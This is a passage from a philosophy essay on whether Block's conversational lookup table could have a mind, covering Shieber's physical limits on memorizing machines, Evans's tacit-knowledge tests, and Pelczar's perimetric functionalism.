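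A judge hears only the conversations that actually take place, and a machine could memorize those with little storage. Shieber uses the idea of an interactive proof, from computer science, to infer from these conversations how the machine would do in others. In such a proof, someone who can't check a claim directly asks random questions until the chance of passing by luck is negligible. Suppose an agent has the general capacity if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and the judge passes it if it succeeds in three quarters of n conversations chosen at random. The probability that an agent without the capacity passes is then below e^(−n/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. Letting the machine fail in half of all conversations doesn't help it much, because halving the table only makes room for conversations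 one bit longer.

How the random questions are chosen matters more than this calculation suggests. Nearly all possible strings of characters are gibberish, and "I don't understand" is a sensible reply to gibberish, so a tiny program could pass a test whose questions were drawn with equal probability from all strings. The judge therefore has to favor the kinds of questions that people ask, and the result concerns a capacity to handle those questions.

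To limit M, Shieber supposes that every cube of space with sides of 10⁻³⁵ meters can store one bit, because storing information at smaller scales would take enough energy to collapse the region into a black hole. He takes the volume of the accessible universe to be at most 10⁷⁹ cubic meters, which gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 670 bits. English carries about one bit per character, so the conversation would be about 140 words long, which takes less than a minute to speak. Even if the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, 800 words would be enough to exceed its capacity. In Block's tree, only the interrogator's words multiply the possibilities, so a conversation with equal turns might have to be twice as long, which would still make a short test.

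These calculations also cast doubt on Block's suggestion that the tapes might fit inside a human head if matter is infinitely divisible. Shieber cites the holographic principle, a result from work on quantum gravity, which says that a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. He uses it to estimate that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits.

A memorizing machine the size of the universe would have another problem, since its replies would take billions of years to arrive. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber takes communication time into account. Storage is useless if light can't travel from it to the judge before the test ends. His calculations give these limits on the length of a test, at 200 spoken words a minute:

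| Memorizing machine | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, ignoring communication time | 36.6 seconds |
| As large as a universe ten times older, ignoring communication time | 37.2 seconds |
| Limited to storage that light could reach during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| As large as the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, storing a terabit per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |

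All but the last row assume one bit in every tiny cube of space. If surface area limits storage instead, the 27 seconds become about 18. Making the machine ten times wider adds only about 0.6 seconds. When communication time is included, the limit no longer depends on the age of the universe, only on physical law and how much information speech carries. Shieber concludes that the objection from memorizing machines fails.

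The same figures limit the transformation that McDermott uses to turn a model of Bertha into a table. In our universe, a compiler could replace at most about the first half minute of conversation with stored replies, and the model would have to produce the rest. Shieber's argument shows that a machine that converses sensibly for an hour doesn't retrieve all its replies, but it leaves open how the machine does produce them. It doesn't exclude a hybrid of table and model, or Block's combination of a few stored trees with a bag of tricks, if that could be made to work.

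### Evidence of a mind and the nature of a mind

Shieber accepts that the table is logically possible. He claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and allows that another argument might show that passing the test isn't enough for intelligence. His calculation and Block's example are compatible because the compactness condition can be understood in two ways. Compactness could make behavior good evidence of a mind, as a fingerprint on a glass is good evidence that someone held it, or it could be part of what having a mind consists in.

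Shieber's calculation supports using compactness as evidence, because in our universe an hour of sensible conversation practically rules out memorization. That would be true even if compactness had nothing to do with what thinking is.

Aaronson supposes that two people would never need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one was convinced that the other was conscious. A finite table could then reproduce either person's side of the exchange, so no theorem about what computers can compute in principle shows that they can't pass the Turing test. Someone who thinks they can't has to argue that any program that passed would need exponential resources. Aaronson sees little hope of proving this, since mathematicians can't yet prove much better defined conjectures about the difficulty of computation, such as P ≠ NP.

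Aaronson then turns to a common reply to Searle, that the Chinese room story makes people imagine something as simple as a giant lookup table. Its defenders argue that to explain how a compact program could converse, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds the reply interesting because it seems to imply that the table isn't sentient, while a program with the same behavior is sentient *because* its resources grow only polynomially. But he is "reluctant to take a position on such a weighty matter."

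His caution seems justified, because the reply supports only the weaker claim. If a compact program has to contain concepts and the ability to reason, its small size is evidence that it has them. But these would still be what made it a mind, and a theory would have to explain what they are.

Compression might connect the two claims. The philosopher Jens Kipper argued in 2019 that intelligence requires data compression. In the counter, the wheel's eight rows replace 2,046 stored outputs, because the outputs depend only on the remainder after division by four. A program that stored the name of Bertha's husband once, instead of repeating it in many entries as McDermott's table does, would have something much more like a belief about him. Compressing the table would in effect reverse McDermott's transformation, moving from stored replies toward stored beliefs.

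But a condition on compression has to specify what must be small. A short program could run the wheel on every sequence of ten inputs, store all 2,046 outputs, and from then on only look them up. It would need little code but a lot of memory. Aaronson mentions time, memory and program length as different resources, and a limit on one needn't limit the others. A limit on size also doesn't determine how a system is organized. The two-bit counter, the ring counter and the wheel are all compact, but the parts of the two counters depend on one another in different ways, and the wheel has no separate parts.

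### An inefficient brain

Pelczar defends a version of input-output functionalism, which rules out an efficiency condition. Even people who don't share this view have a reason to reject the condition, because an inefficient brain is possible.

In a world where energy and space are so plentiful that natural selection never rewards efficiency, a creature could have a brain organized like Bertha's, with one wasteful addition. Before each message arrives, the brain makes a copy of itself for every message that could come next. Only the copy assigned to the actual message works out a reply, but every copy multiplies again before the next message. If k messages are possible each time, there are about kᵀ copies after T messages. The copy that replies still has Bertha's memories and uses them as she does. It is hard to see why the idle copies would stop the creature from thinking. If they don't,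 avoiding exponential growth isn't necessary for having a mind.

A defender of the size condition could apply it only to the part of a system that produces the replies. The wasteful brain would then meet the condition, because the copy that replies is no larger than Bertha's brain. But the lookup table would meet it too, because it uses only a small part of itself in any one conversation. The condition therefore excludes both systems if it applies to the whole of each, and neither if it applies only to the parts in use. Separating them requires saying that the copy is organized like Bertha and the table isn't, and then size no longer matters.

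Compactness doesn't seem sufficient either. The machine discussed earlier holds Bertha's whole condition in one undivided state. If that condition had only three hundred two-valued parts and there were two possible inputs at each step, the machine's state table would have 2³⁰¹ rows. A lookup table for three hundred steps has 2³⁰¹ − 2 entries, almost the same number. The state table meets Shieber's condition because it doesn't need to grow for longer conversations, while the lookup table fails it. The state table's reuse of rows might be a reason to treat the two differently, but someone who objects to the lookup table because it retrieves every reply from an astronomically long list should object to the state table too.

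### Block's simulators

Block gives more direct examples of systems that needn't explode combinatorially and might still lack intelligence. In the first, a computer starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in Bertha's body. It calculates how the light from her screen would affect them and so how her fingers would move on the keys. (Block assumes Newtonian mechanics for simplicity.) A robot controlled by the computer would behave as she would in any situation. The computer solves the same equations repeatedly, so equipment that could simulate her for an hour might simulate her for a decade. Block thinks that when the robot appears to be doing philosophy, the computer is only calculating trajectories to mimic someone who does philosophy.

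The second simulator uses a theory of Bertha's neurons and a record of their current states. Aaronson estimates that a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. Neither number increases with the length of the conversation. The third simulator uses a theory of her psychology and tracks the states of her psychological mechanisms. Block considers it more likely than the other two to be possible under the laws of nature.

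Block argues only against the third, and only briefly. The robot turns each input into a description, the computer deduces from the theory what Bertha would do, and another mechanism carries out that behavior. Block finds it "hardly obvious" that manipulating descriptions of someone's thinking is itself thinking. To strengthen this intuition, he replaces the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual in Chinese describing the mechanisms. When someone asks the robot for its favorite philosopher, the tiny person works out that the robot should make the noise "Heraclitus", without understanding the question or the answer.

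Block warns against relying on this kind of intuition. He cites the philosopher William Lycan's point that a molecule-sized observer, watching other molecules bounce around in someone's sensory cortex, would find it just as absurd that they had anything to do with experience. Block also calls the simulators only "arguably" unintelligent. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that the claim went too far, even if its hedges made it literally true.

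In a note, Block gives a reason that doesn't depend on the intuition. He would count some systems run by symbol-manipulating little people as intelligent, but he says this robot isn't one of them because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. That reason concerns organization and may count in favor of the simulators. The psychological simulator stores the current states of Bertha's mechanisms and calculates each change from those states and the input. If the computer keeps a separate record for each mechanism, changing the record for her memory of her nephew would change the later records much as changing the memory would change her later thoughts.

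Under Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, the neural simulator could count as conscious for the same reason. Suppose the computer keeps a record for each neuron, and each record's next value depends on the other records in the way that the neuron's next state depends on its neighbors. The computer then has the organization of Bertha's brain at the neural level. A programmer would call the records descriptions, but the principle requires only that they cause one another to change in the right pattern. A single processor may have to update them one at a time, but Chalmers extends his argument to a clerk who updates written records in the same way. On this view, the simulator has Bertha's experiences, but it doesn't calculate them, just as her neurons don't.

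Pelczar classifies Chalmers as a mainstream functionalist, who ties the mind to the detailed processing of neurons throughout the brain but allows other materials to carry it out. He places Block at the opposite end from behaviorism, among the organicists, who think a mind like ours requires a biological organism. An organicist can reject the neural simulator because it lacks electrochemical signaling. But that objection concerns its material, and it would exclude the lookup table too, whatever the table's size or method of retrieval.

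The other two simulators are harder cases for Chalmers. A computer that tracks particles may have no fixed set of records for each neuron, because atoms move in and out of cells. A counter whose digits keep moving to new places in virtual memory raises the same problem, and Chalmers would like to count it as an implementation. The psychological simulator shares Bertha's organization only at the level of her psychological mechanisms, so the principle applies to it only if that level is fine enough. But if the theory the computer uses consisted only of statements about what Bertha would say after each possible conversation, the computer could deduce her replies without representing any of her mechanisms, and the simulator would be a lookup table.

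## Dependence of later states on earlier ones

A computer that simulates Bertha's mechanisms calculates each of their states from earlier ones. The lookup table only moves from one stored reply to another. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argued in 2007 that this is why it has no mind. Pelczar quotes their argument at length and rejects it.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson start with simple devices, such as a sundial or a carburettor, where the state that lets the device work on Monday is a major cause of its ability to work on Tuesday. A person's responses on Tuesday also depend on what happens to her in between and what she thinks about it. They say that this variety of influences helps give people the flexibility that makes them intelligent, and that the causal links between earlier and later thoughts are crucial.

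The lookup tree seems to lack these links. Its programmers wrote nearly all of it beforehand, and during a conversation "the only thing that varies is which node is active." A node is one place in the tree, together with the replies available there. According to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, the state that governs an early reply plays the wrong kind of role in causing the state that governs a later one.

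### The open sheet and the demon's notebook

In Pelczar's version of the machine, a computer controls a body with an Excel workbook, and the active node is the open sheet. He replies that the open sheet depends on which sheets were open before and on the inputs the machine has received. Having many sheets lets the computer learn, whereas with only one it would always respond to the same input in the same way, like a typewriter. Pelczar therefore calls the machine adaptive and says it just achieves this with a different architecture.

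The reply shows that the machine's later states depend on its earlier ones. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson can accept that, because they object to the kind of dependence. Suppose the interrogator leaves for ten minutes. Bertha goes over what she has said, realizes she gave the wrong year for her wedding, and types a correction. In the workbook, the machine opens a series of sheets during the silence. Each has a row for "no message" that tells the machine to type nothing and gives the number of the next sheet. An engineer could erase every other row on these sheets and the correction would still appear on time, because the sheets only direct the machine to the next one. But if Bertha had lost her memory of the wedding during those ten minutes, she wouldn't have typed the correction.

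Pelczar also asks why it should matter that someone wrote the table in advance. Suppose that before he was born, a demon with complete knowledge of physics wrote down every set of input-output dispositions his brain could ever have. The notebook obviously wouldn't stop him from having a mind. One could object that the notebook doesn't affect his brain, whereas the table's entries control the machine, so Pelczar then gives the notebook a causal role. He imagines that no state of his brain can produce the next one. Instead, at each moment, the demon considers the brain's previous states and its present input, finds the right page, and puts the brain into the state described there. Many early modern philosophers thought that all causation over time worked like this, with God in the demon's place. They may have been wrong, but their theory didn't imply that people have no beliefs.

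This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that writing the entries in advance disqualifies the table. It also shows that one belief can lead to another through an intermediary. But Pelczar also claims that there is no appreciable difference between the demon's brain and Blockhead's, which doesn't follow. If a surgeon altered Bertha's memory so that her nephew was a plumber, the demon would take the altered memory into account and turn to a different page. Her memories would still affect her later thoughts, with the demon's help. To make her brain work like the table, the demon would have to ignore the brain's contents and choose each page from the list of past inputs alone. He would then undo the surgeon's change at the next moment. It is far less clear that a brain treated this way would be reasoning, and the early modern theory doesn't support saying so, because on that theory God responds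 to the state a person is actually in.

### One cause for many sentences

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson still need an account of the right kind of dependence, and a debate about language suggests one. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans asked how one theory of what a speaker knows could be better than another if both give every sentence the same meaning. Crispin Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) sets out Evans's example, a small language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each of its 100 sentences combines one name with one predicate. If a stands for John and F means "is bald", then Fa is true if and only if John is bald.

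Suppose Amy and Ben both understand all 100 sentences. Amy has a separate entry in her memory for each sentence. Ben has one state for each of the 20 words and a rule for combining them. They use the sentences in exactly the same way.

Evans says, roughly, that a speaker tacitly knows that *a* stands for John if, whenever he knows what a predicate means and hears it combined with *a*, he is disposed to judge that the sentence is true if and only if the predicate applies to John. Amy and Ben make the same judgments, so to distinguish them Evans requires a disposition in a "full-blooded" sense, meaning an underlying state that causes the judgments. In Ben, two word states explain his reaction to each sentence, and each word state helps to explain his reactions to ten sentences, whereas each of Amy's entries explains her reaction to only one.

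Evans thought that a good account of the speaker's nervous system would be decisive, but that the way people lose and acquire words could already be strong evidence. If damage destroys one of Amy's entries, she loses one sentence. If it destroys Ben's state for a, he loses the ten sentences about John. If he also loses F, he loses nineteen sentences in all, because one sentence contains both words. If someone then adds an eleventh name, k, and explains that Fk is true if and only if Kate is bald, an undamaged Ben can understand all ten sentences with k. Amy has learned only one of them and needs nine more lessons to learn the rest.

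Patterns of loss can mislead, however. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a case devised by Martin Davies, who developed Evans's proposal in a 1987 paper. Like Amy, a speaker has 100 separate entries, but hers are stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that needs two types of nutrient. If the supply of a nutrient fails, she forgets ten sentences at once, just as if she had lost a word. According to Davies, the supply has nothing to do with the content of the entries, so he adds a test of revision. If Ben finds out that "a" really stands for Jim, he changes one state and so changes his understanding of ten sentences, whereas the speaker with the grid has to correct ten entries.

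Revision can also reveal whether a speaker has a separate state for the rule that combines words. Suppose Cleo has no such state but has built the rule into each of her ten predicates. If everyone discovers that sentences in this language describe the past, so that Fa means that John was bald, Ben only has to change his rule:

| | Amy | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker stores | 100 sentences | 20 words and a rule | 20 words, with the rule inside each predicate |
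| Sentences lost with one name | Has no entry for a name | 10 | 10 |
| Sentences gained from one lesson about k | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Changes needed if a stands for Jim | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes needed if every sentence is about the past | 100 | 1 | 10 |

In the title of his paper, Davies asks whether a five percent difference can matter, apparently meaning the difference between Cleo's twenty items and Ben's twenty-one. Evans counted only twenty states in a speaker like Ben. Wright objects that Evans's definitions for names and predicates already commit the speaker to combining them correctly, which makes the combination rule redundant.

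Wright also objects to calling any of this knowledge of what words mean, because one could instead describe Ben by listing the meanings of the 100 sentences and adding that a single neural state is involved in all ten of those that contain a. The objection counts against Evans's idea of tacit knowledge, but it relies on the causal difference between Ben and Amy, which is what matters for Bertha and her table.

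### Damage, learning and revision in the table

Suppose programmers build a lookup table to translate this language in sessions of up to three sentences. They need an entry for each possible sequence:

100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,100 entries.

Amy uses the same entry for Fa whenever she hears it. The table has 10,101 entries for Fa, one for each history that could end with it, although they all hold the same translation. Erasing one makes the machine fail on Fa only after one particular history. Removing the name a completely would mean erasing 101,010 entries. So the table shares even less between its responses than Amy does.

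Block's machine is built in the same way, with the name of Bertha's husband, Herb, repeated in an immense number of replies. The programmers could imitate Davies's grid by keeping every reply that mentions Herb on one reel of tape, so that all of them might be lost together. But if the reel failed, the machine would just stop typing at those points. If Bertha forgot her husband's name, she would probably say so and be upset.

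Evans's tests must involve this sort of interference with the inside of the machine, because conversation alone can't reveal the difference. If the interrogator mentions that his sister is called Olga, Bertha can use the name in later replies. If he then says he meant Helga, she switches to that name. An hour later she may have forgotten both. The table gives the same replies, because the programmers worked out what Bertha would say in each case. Learning, revision and forgetting caused by what the interrogator types are part of her input-output dispositions, so any behavioral twin will reproduce them. They are good evidence about human speakers only because no human could have stored a reply to every possible conversation history.

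Even interfering with the table can make it look more like Ben than one would expect. One version of the machine keeps a transcript. If the interrogator mentioned his sister Olga and someone then changed "Olga" to "Helga" in that line of the transcript, all the machine's later replies about her would change accordingly. For anything said during the conversation, then, the table has a single stored item that helps to cause many replies. It lacks such items only for what Bertha knew beforehand, such as her husband's name.

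A defender of the table could therefore put Bertha's earlier knowledge into the transcript too. The programmers could imagine a woman with Bertha's temperament and command of English but no memories, and build a table for a very long conversation that begins with someone telling her everything Bertha remembers. They would then start the machine with that part of the transcript already filled in. If an engineer changed the line about the nephew to make him a plumber, all the machine's later replies about him would change to match. This machine would pass the tests of damage and revision for Bertha's memories, though it would still only search a list.

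*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why nobody should be able to find a counterpart of the nutrient story that defeats the revision test. The machine with a biography comes close to being one, but falls short because the line about the nephew does carry the relevant information. However, the steps that lead from the machine's memories to its replies have no common cause. The programmers wrote a separate entry for each combination of biography and conversation, so no single fault could stop the machine from drawing a certain kind of conclusion, whereas a single fault in Ben's rule would stop him from combining any name with any predicate. A condition meant to exclude this machine has to apply to reasoning as well as to memory.

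### Inference

Evans denied that Ben's word states are beliefs, because Ben uses them only to understand sentences. Wright illustrates the point with a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. A person who believes the food is poisonous may also keep it from her family, or take a little every day to build up resistance. If the rat began hiding the food from its young and putting it in an experimenter's tea, there would be some reason to say it had the belief too. A robot controlled by Bertha's table would do whatever she would do with poison, so it would pass any test of flexible behavior. But beliefs must also produce other beliefs, and it is less obvious that anything in the table does this.

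Pelczar illustrates the requirement with someone who hears a rooster, believes that if the rooster is crowing the sun is about to rise, and concludes that the sun is about to rise. This counts as an inference only if the conclusion depends on the other two beliefs. Otherwise, the person has merely had three thoughts in a row. A bad inference still counts, such as concluding from the rooster's silence that the sun isn't about to rise.

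Most functionalists would say that each belief involves a state deep in the brain, and that inference requires one such state to depend on others. Pelczar says the same about input-output states, which are the conditions a brain is in when it has certain dispositions to respond to inputs. Believing that the rooster is crowing and believing that the sun is about to rise are two such states. The table has the same input-output states as Bertha, and Pelczar says they depend on one another in the same way. He concludes that it reasons as much as she does.

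Pelczar admits that not every kind of dependence is enough for inference. If the thought about the rooster gives someone a stroke that happens to leave him believing the sun is about to rise, he hasn't inferred it. Pelczar mentions two conditions that might exclude this case, without endorsing either. The thinker might have to hold the conclusion in all similar possible situations in which he holds the premises, or the premises might have to make it highly probable that he holds it. The table satisfies both conditions, since Bertha does. But so do two barometers on the same wall, which fall together although neither moves the other. So these conditions may exclude the stroke, but they can't show that one state produces another.

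The workbook allows a more direct test. Suppose the open sheet makes the machine say "Yes" if anyone asks whether a crowing rooster means that sunrise is near. An engineer changes that row, and every other row where someone raises the subject, so that the machine would deny it. He doesn't change the row for the sound of a rooster. When the rooster crows, the computer finds this row and opens the next sheet, and the robot gets up to open the curtains. By most of the usual signs, the machine no longer believes that crowing means sunrise is near, but it still acts as if it expects the sunrise. If someone removed that belief from Bertha, the crowing wouldn't make her expect the sunrise.

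Pelczar has a reasonable answer to this. Expecting the sunrise on hearing a rooster is one of the dispositions that make up the belief about roosters, so the engineer removed only part of that belief. If he had also changed the row for the sound, the robot would have stayed in bed. So the conclusion does depend on the premise, but only because the premise partly consists in a disposition to reach the conclusion. In the table, this belief is a collection of rows, and an engineer can change any of them without changing the others. In Bertha, a single state presumably underlies both her answers to questions about roosters and her expectation of the sunrise. Whether relations among input-output states are enough for inference therefore depends on whether a belief is a collection of dispositions or, as on Evans's full-blooded conception, the state that underlies them. Pelczar's parallel doesn't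 settle this, because he assumes that beliefs are input-output states.

He also suggests that input-output functionalists could identify each belief with a state of the whole brain and say that its input-output properties make it a belief. They could then accept the usual functionalist account of inference. This preserves their account of human reasoning, but it doesn't work for the table. The whole state of the workbook at any moment is the open sheet, so all the machine's beliefs would be the same state. One sheet would lead to the next, and the machine's belief about roosters would be no more responsible for the conclusion than its belief that voles are mammals.

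### What a common-cause condition excludes

A common-cause condition would require a system's responses to related inputs to come from shared states or mechanisms. This would apply to its ways of reasoning as well as its memories. The condition excludes the recording and both forms of Block's machine. It also excludes the machine with a biography, if the condition covers the steps of reasoning. Unlike a condition on efficiency, it doesn't depend on size, so it excludes small lookup tables as well as large ones.

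The condition differs from Chalmers's requirement that a system have separately variable parts. The wheel that counts to four fails his requirement but meets the condition, because a single mechanism gives it a quarter turn from every position. If that mechanism breaks, the wheel stops counting whatever its position, much as Ben fails with every sentence when he loses his rule. The enormous machine that holds Bertha's whole condition in one undivided state fails if its state table has a physically separate row for each pair of state and input. The rows that concern her nephew then share no mechanism. The machine could come closer to passing if one mechanism produced many of those rows.

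The condition would exclude too much if it demanded one state for each word or belief. A brain might spread its knowledge of a name over many neurons that also serve other names. Damage would then make a speaker slightly worse with every sentence instead of leaving him unable to use ten of them. Wright sees no reason in advance to expect a one-to-one match between the items in a theory and the states of a nervous system. He compares the theorist of meaning to someone trying to explain how pigeons find their way home, who first works out a program that would do this and then asks how the bird embodies it. On this view, a common cause could be a way of processing that uses many neurons at once. Brains could then meet the condition, but it would be harder to apply, because the table's searching device is also common to everything the machine does. One would have to add, as Davies does about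 the nutrients, that the shared mechanism must be sensitive to the information in question. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* objects that Davies doesn't say what information is in this context.

Requiring common causes everywhere would also be too strict. Bertha probably says "How do you do?" without combining the meanings of four words, and people learn many proverbs and prayers whole. A speaker could store fifty of Evans's sentences as Amy does and work out the other fifty as Ben does, so the condition has to allow for degrees. That is less of a problem for intelligence, which plausibly comes in degrees, than for whether a system feels anything.

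Evans's example also doesn't show that a system without common causes has no mind. Amy understands all 100 sentences. She has beliefs about John and knows what it is to be bald, and she differs from Ben only in how she gets from a sentence to its meaning. Having separate entries for sentences doesn't make her mindless, because she presumably has common causes for everything else she thinks. The table has only separate entries. To conclude that it doesn't think, one has to hold that thinking requires beliefs to be underlying states, each able to affect many other beliefs and actions. The ordinary idea of reasoning from one belief to another gives that claim some support, but an input-output functionalist will reject it.

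## The case for saying that the table has a mind

Besides answering objections to the table, Pelczar gives two arguments that having a belief consists in having a brain with certain input-output properties, and a third that any brain with the same input-output properties as a conscious being's has the same experiences. If these arguments succeed, Bertha's lookup table thinks and feels as she does. He says that nearly all experts hold stricter views. In May 2026, Pelczar listed the paper as forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Synthese*.

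In Pelczar's version of the machine, a surgeon removes Bertha's brain, keeps it alive in a vat, and puts a small radio on each side of every cut nerve, so that her brain and body exchange the same signals as before. The surgeon then takes the radios off the brain and connects them to the computer that runs the workbook. Her body still behaves as it would have and keeps all its dispositions to behave. The receivers now do the job of the brain's sensory neurons, which Pelczar calls its input surface, and the transmitters do the job of its motor neurons, the output surface. The workbook replaces everything between the two surfaces, which he calls the internal wiring.

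A brain's input-output properties, in this sense, are the states of its input and output surfaces over time and how the output surface depends on the input surface. The workbook shares all of these with Bertha's brain.

### Two arguments about belief

We infer other people's beliefs from what they do. Pelczar calls behavior "mindlike" if we normally take it as evidence of a mind, and he thinks that mindlike dispositions are better evidence than behavior. An atheist who plays a believer on stage says what a believer would say, but he would deny that God exists if a friend asked him in the dressing room. The causal argument is about both:

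- C1. The features mainly responsible for our mindlike behavior and dispositions are our cognitive features.
- C2. The features mainly responsible for them are input-output features of our brains.
- C3. So our cognitive features are input-output features of our brains.

Features are "mainly responsible" if they are typically the immediate causes of the behavior and directly sustain the dispositions. Pelczar takes C1 to be common sense. We think Bertha recommends her nephew because she believes he knows physics, not that the belief merely accompanies the recommendation. He doesn't claim that C1 is necessarily true or that reflection alone could establish it. He regards C2 as uncontroversial, except in the case of some reflexes.

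A critic will probably reply that beliefs lie in the wiring that gives the brain its input-output properties. Pelczar answers that the critic needs a reason to think the wiring is necessary for belief. He rejects the usual reasons, which concern the table's inefficiency, its fixed entries and the way it draws conclusions.

His evolutionary argument starts from the claim that the main evolved properties of our brains, apart from those that control such things as breathing, are cognitive (E1). They are also the properties by which our brains give our bodies advantageous dispositions to behave (E2). So our cognitive properties are the ones that do this (E3). The properties that do this are the brain's input-output properties (E4), so our cognitive properties are input-output properties (E5). Natural selection also acts on the wiring, because a brain that wastes energy or breaks down easily is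 a disadvantage. But every organ has to be durable and economical, and on this argument brains differ from lungs in the behavior they produce.

Pelczar admits that E1 is open to dispute, since cognition might depend as much on how a brain performs its main function as on the fact that it does. E4 also faces a difficulty, because selection can act only on what organisms actually did. It couldn't have favored Bertha's ancestors over creatures that would have behaved differently only in situations that none of them ever met. Yet the input-output properties that she shares with the table include her responses to all such situations, from teletypes to pages of gibberish. She has those dispositions because her ancestors' genes built a brain that copes with new situations. So the argument gives some reason to link cognition with useful behavior, but it doesn't favor the complete list of dispositions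 over the mechanism that produces them.

### Causes and summaries

C2 seems obvious partly because it covers two kinds of feature: the activity of the motor neurons, and the disposition of the output surface to respond in certain ways to signals at the input surface. The motor neurons' activity does cause Bertha's fingers to move. But she still believes that her nephew is a professor when she is sitting still, so the belief can't be a pattern of firing in those neurons. It would have to be a disposition, which may not cause her reply but only summarize what deeper states would cause.

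After the inputs 1, 1, the two-bit counter, the wheel and the lookup table are all disposed to output a 1 when two more 1s have arrived. An engineer can explain the counter's output by saying that a was 0 and b was 1, and then applying the rules twice. The engineer could also say that the counter was in a condition in which two more 1s would produce an output of 1. That description is true of all three machines, but it comes close to repeating what happened.

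But such explanations aren't always empty. If someone asks why the kitchen radio is playing the news, a good answer is that it is tuned to the news station. A radio is tuned to a station when its sound depends in the right way on the signals at its antenna, whatever circuit produces that dependence. Describing the circuit would add little, because a radio with a different circuit would have played the same program. Pelczar says something similar about Bertha's brain: if it had been wired differently but had the same input-output properties, her body would have had the same dispositions. He accepts that in the actual world a brain has its input-output dispositions largely because of its wiring. But he thinks they are properties in their own right, since there are possible worlds in which the two surfaces depend on each other in the right way with nothing between them.

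So C2 is defensible if believing something is like being tuned to a station. But then C1, which says that beliefs are *immediate* causes of behavior, becomes harder to defend. Bertha's belief about her nephew makes her recommend him only because she also wants to be helpful and decides to type his name. As Chisholm and Geach pointed out against the behaviorists, a belief produces little behavior by itself. If "immediate" means that nothing comes between the state and the behavior, her decision is an immediate cause but her belief isn't. If it allows a few steps in between, states deep in the wiring also count, and C2 is no longer uncontroversial.

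Pelczar could answer that he needs only Bertha's whole cognitive condition, in which beliefs, desires and decisions act together, and that her brain's entire input-output profile is directly responsible for what she does. This would be enough for the table, since it has the whole profile. But C1 was supposed to be supported by common sense, and people ordinarily think that particular beliefs cause particular actions, whereas a profile isn't divided into beliefs. The argument does require anyone who thinks that wiring matters to explain why belief isn't like being tuned, but it doesn't show that they can't.

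### Armstrong, Lewis and the perimeter

David Armstrong and David Lewis had already defined mental states by their typical causes and effects, but Pelczar thinks each chose the wrong input-output properties.

For Armstrong, a mental state is a state of a person that is apt to bring about a certain sort of behavior. This allows a paralyzed person to have beliefs, since her brain could still produce the right behavior in a working body. But brains have too many such powers. Suppose a surgeon disconnects the brain of Joe, who is sane, and reconnects it to his body with the nerves rearranged, so that the body behaves insanely. Nothing in his brain has changed, so Joe presumably hasn't gone mad. But his brain must always have had the power to produce insane behavior, given the right connections, so Armstrong's view seems to imply that he was insane all along.

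Lewis's solution was to ask what a brain state normally does in the person's population. Joe's brain states don't normally produce insane behavior in human beings, so he is sane. Pelczar objects by imagining a person just assembled by a freak collision of atoms. Her brain is exactly like Bertha's, but her nerves are connected so that she acts as if voles were lizards. She is the only member of her population, so what her brain states do in her is what they normally do, and on Lewis's view she believes that voles are lizards. His view also implies that if she were completely paralyzed, she would believe nothing. And if the brain states that produce belief behavior in half of a population produced desire behavior in the other half, no state would normally play the role of belief, so on his view nobody in that population would have beliefs.

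These results come from making a person's beliefs depend on her body or her neighbors. Pelczar's own view, perimetric functionalism, identifies cognitive properties with input-output properties that a brain has intrinsically, so that it could have them even if nothing else existed. They include the activity of the brain's input and output elements at various times, and conditional probabilities such as this one:

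Pr(output surface in state Sₒ a moment from now | input surface in state Sᵢ now, and the brain survives) = x

Here x is suitably high. The elements can be neurons or prostheses. Joe's brain keeps these properties when the surgeon rearranges his nerves. A paralyzed person or a brain in a vat also has them.

Pelczar disagrees with Armstrong and Lewis on two other points. They thought that we can discover the connection between belief and behavior by reflecting on the concept of belief, but he thinks the connection is contingent. They identified conscious experiences with input-output states, but he thinks that experiences are distinct from those states and that laws of nature connect the two.

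The first of these departures leaves Pelczar without an obvious explanation of why a certain state counts as a belief. Lewis can say that it counts because it normally does what beliefs do. Pelczar has to start with human beings and attribute beliefs to other things based on their resemblance to humans. If explorers found a spacecraft full of living alien brains in vats, with no bodies and with surfaces quite unlike ours, they couldn't use perimetric functionalism to work out what the aliens were thinking. This problem doesn't arise for Bertha's table, because its surfaces behave exactly as hers do.

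One can draw different perimeters around and inside the same system, though, as in a case Pelczar discusses. The case is based on a similar one by Searle. Your brain is in a body just like the film star Jackie Chan's. One device receives signals from the body's sense organs and sends your brain the signals it would have received in your own body. A second device receives your brain's output and works the body's muscles as Chan's brain would. It seems absurd that you would come to know Chinese this way, and Pelczar agrees that you wouldn't, because there are two thinkers. One has your brain and your beliefs, many of them now false, such as the belief that you are reading. The other has Chan's beliefs, with the two devices as its surfaces and your brain as part of its wiring.

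### Switching a belief and disconnecting it

Perimetric functionalism implies that a change inside a brain can alter a belief only if it also alters the brain's perimetric properties. Pelczar tests this with what he calls deep brain double-switching. Suppose scientists have found a part of Bertha's brain, X, that is in one state whenever she believes her nephew is a professor and in another whenever she believes he isn't. A surgeon puts X into the second state and at the same moment alters its connections so that the switch has no effect on the rest of her brain. On Pelczar's view, Bertha still believes her nephew is a professor, although X is now in the state that had always accompanied the opposite belief.

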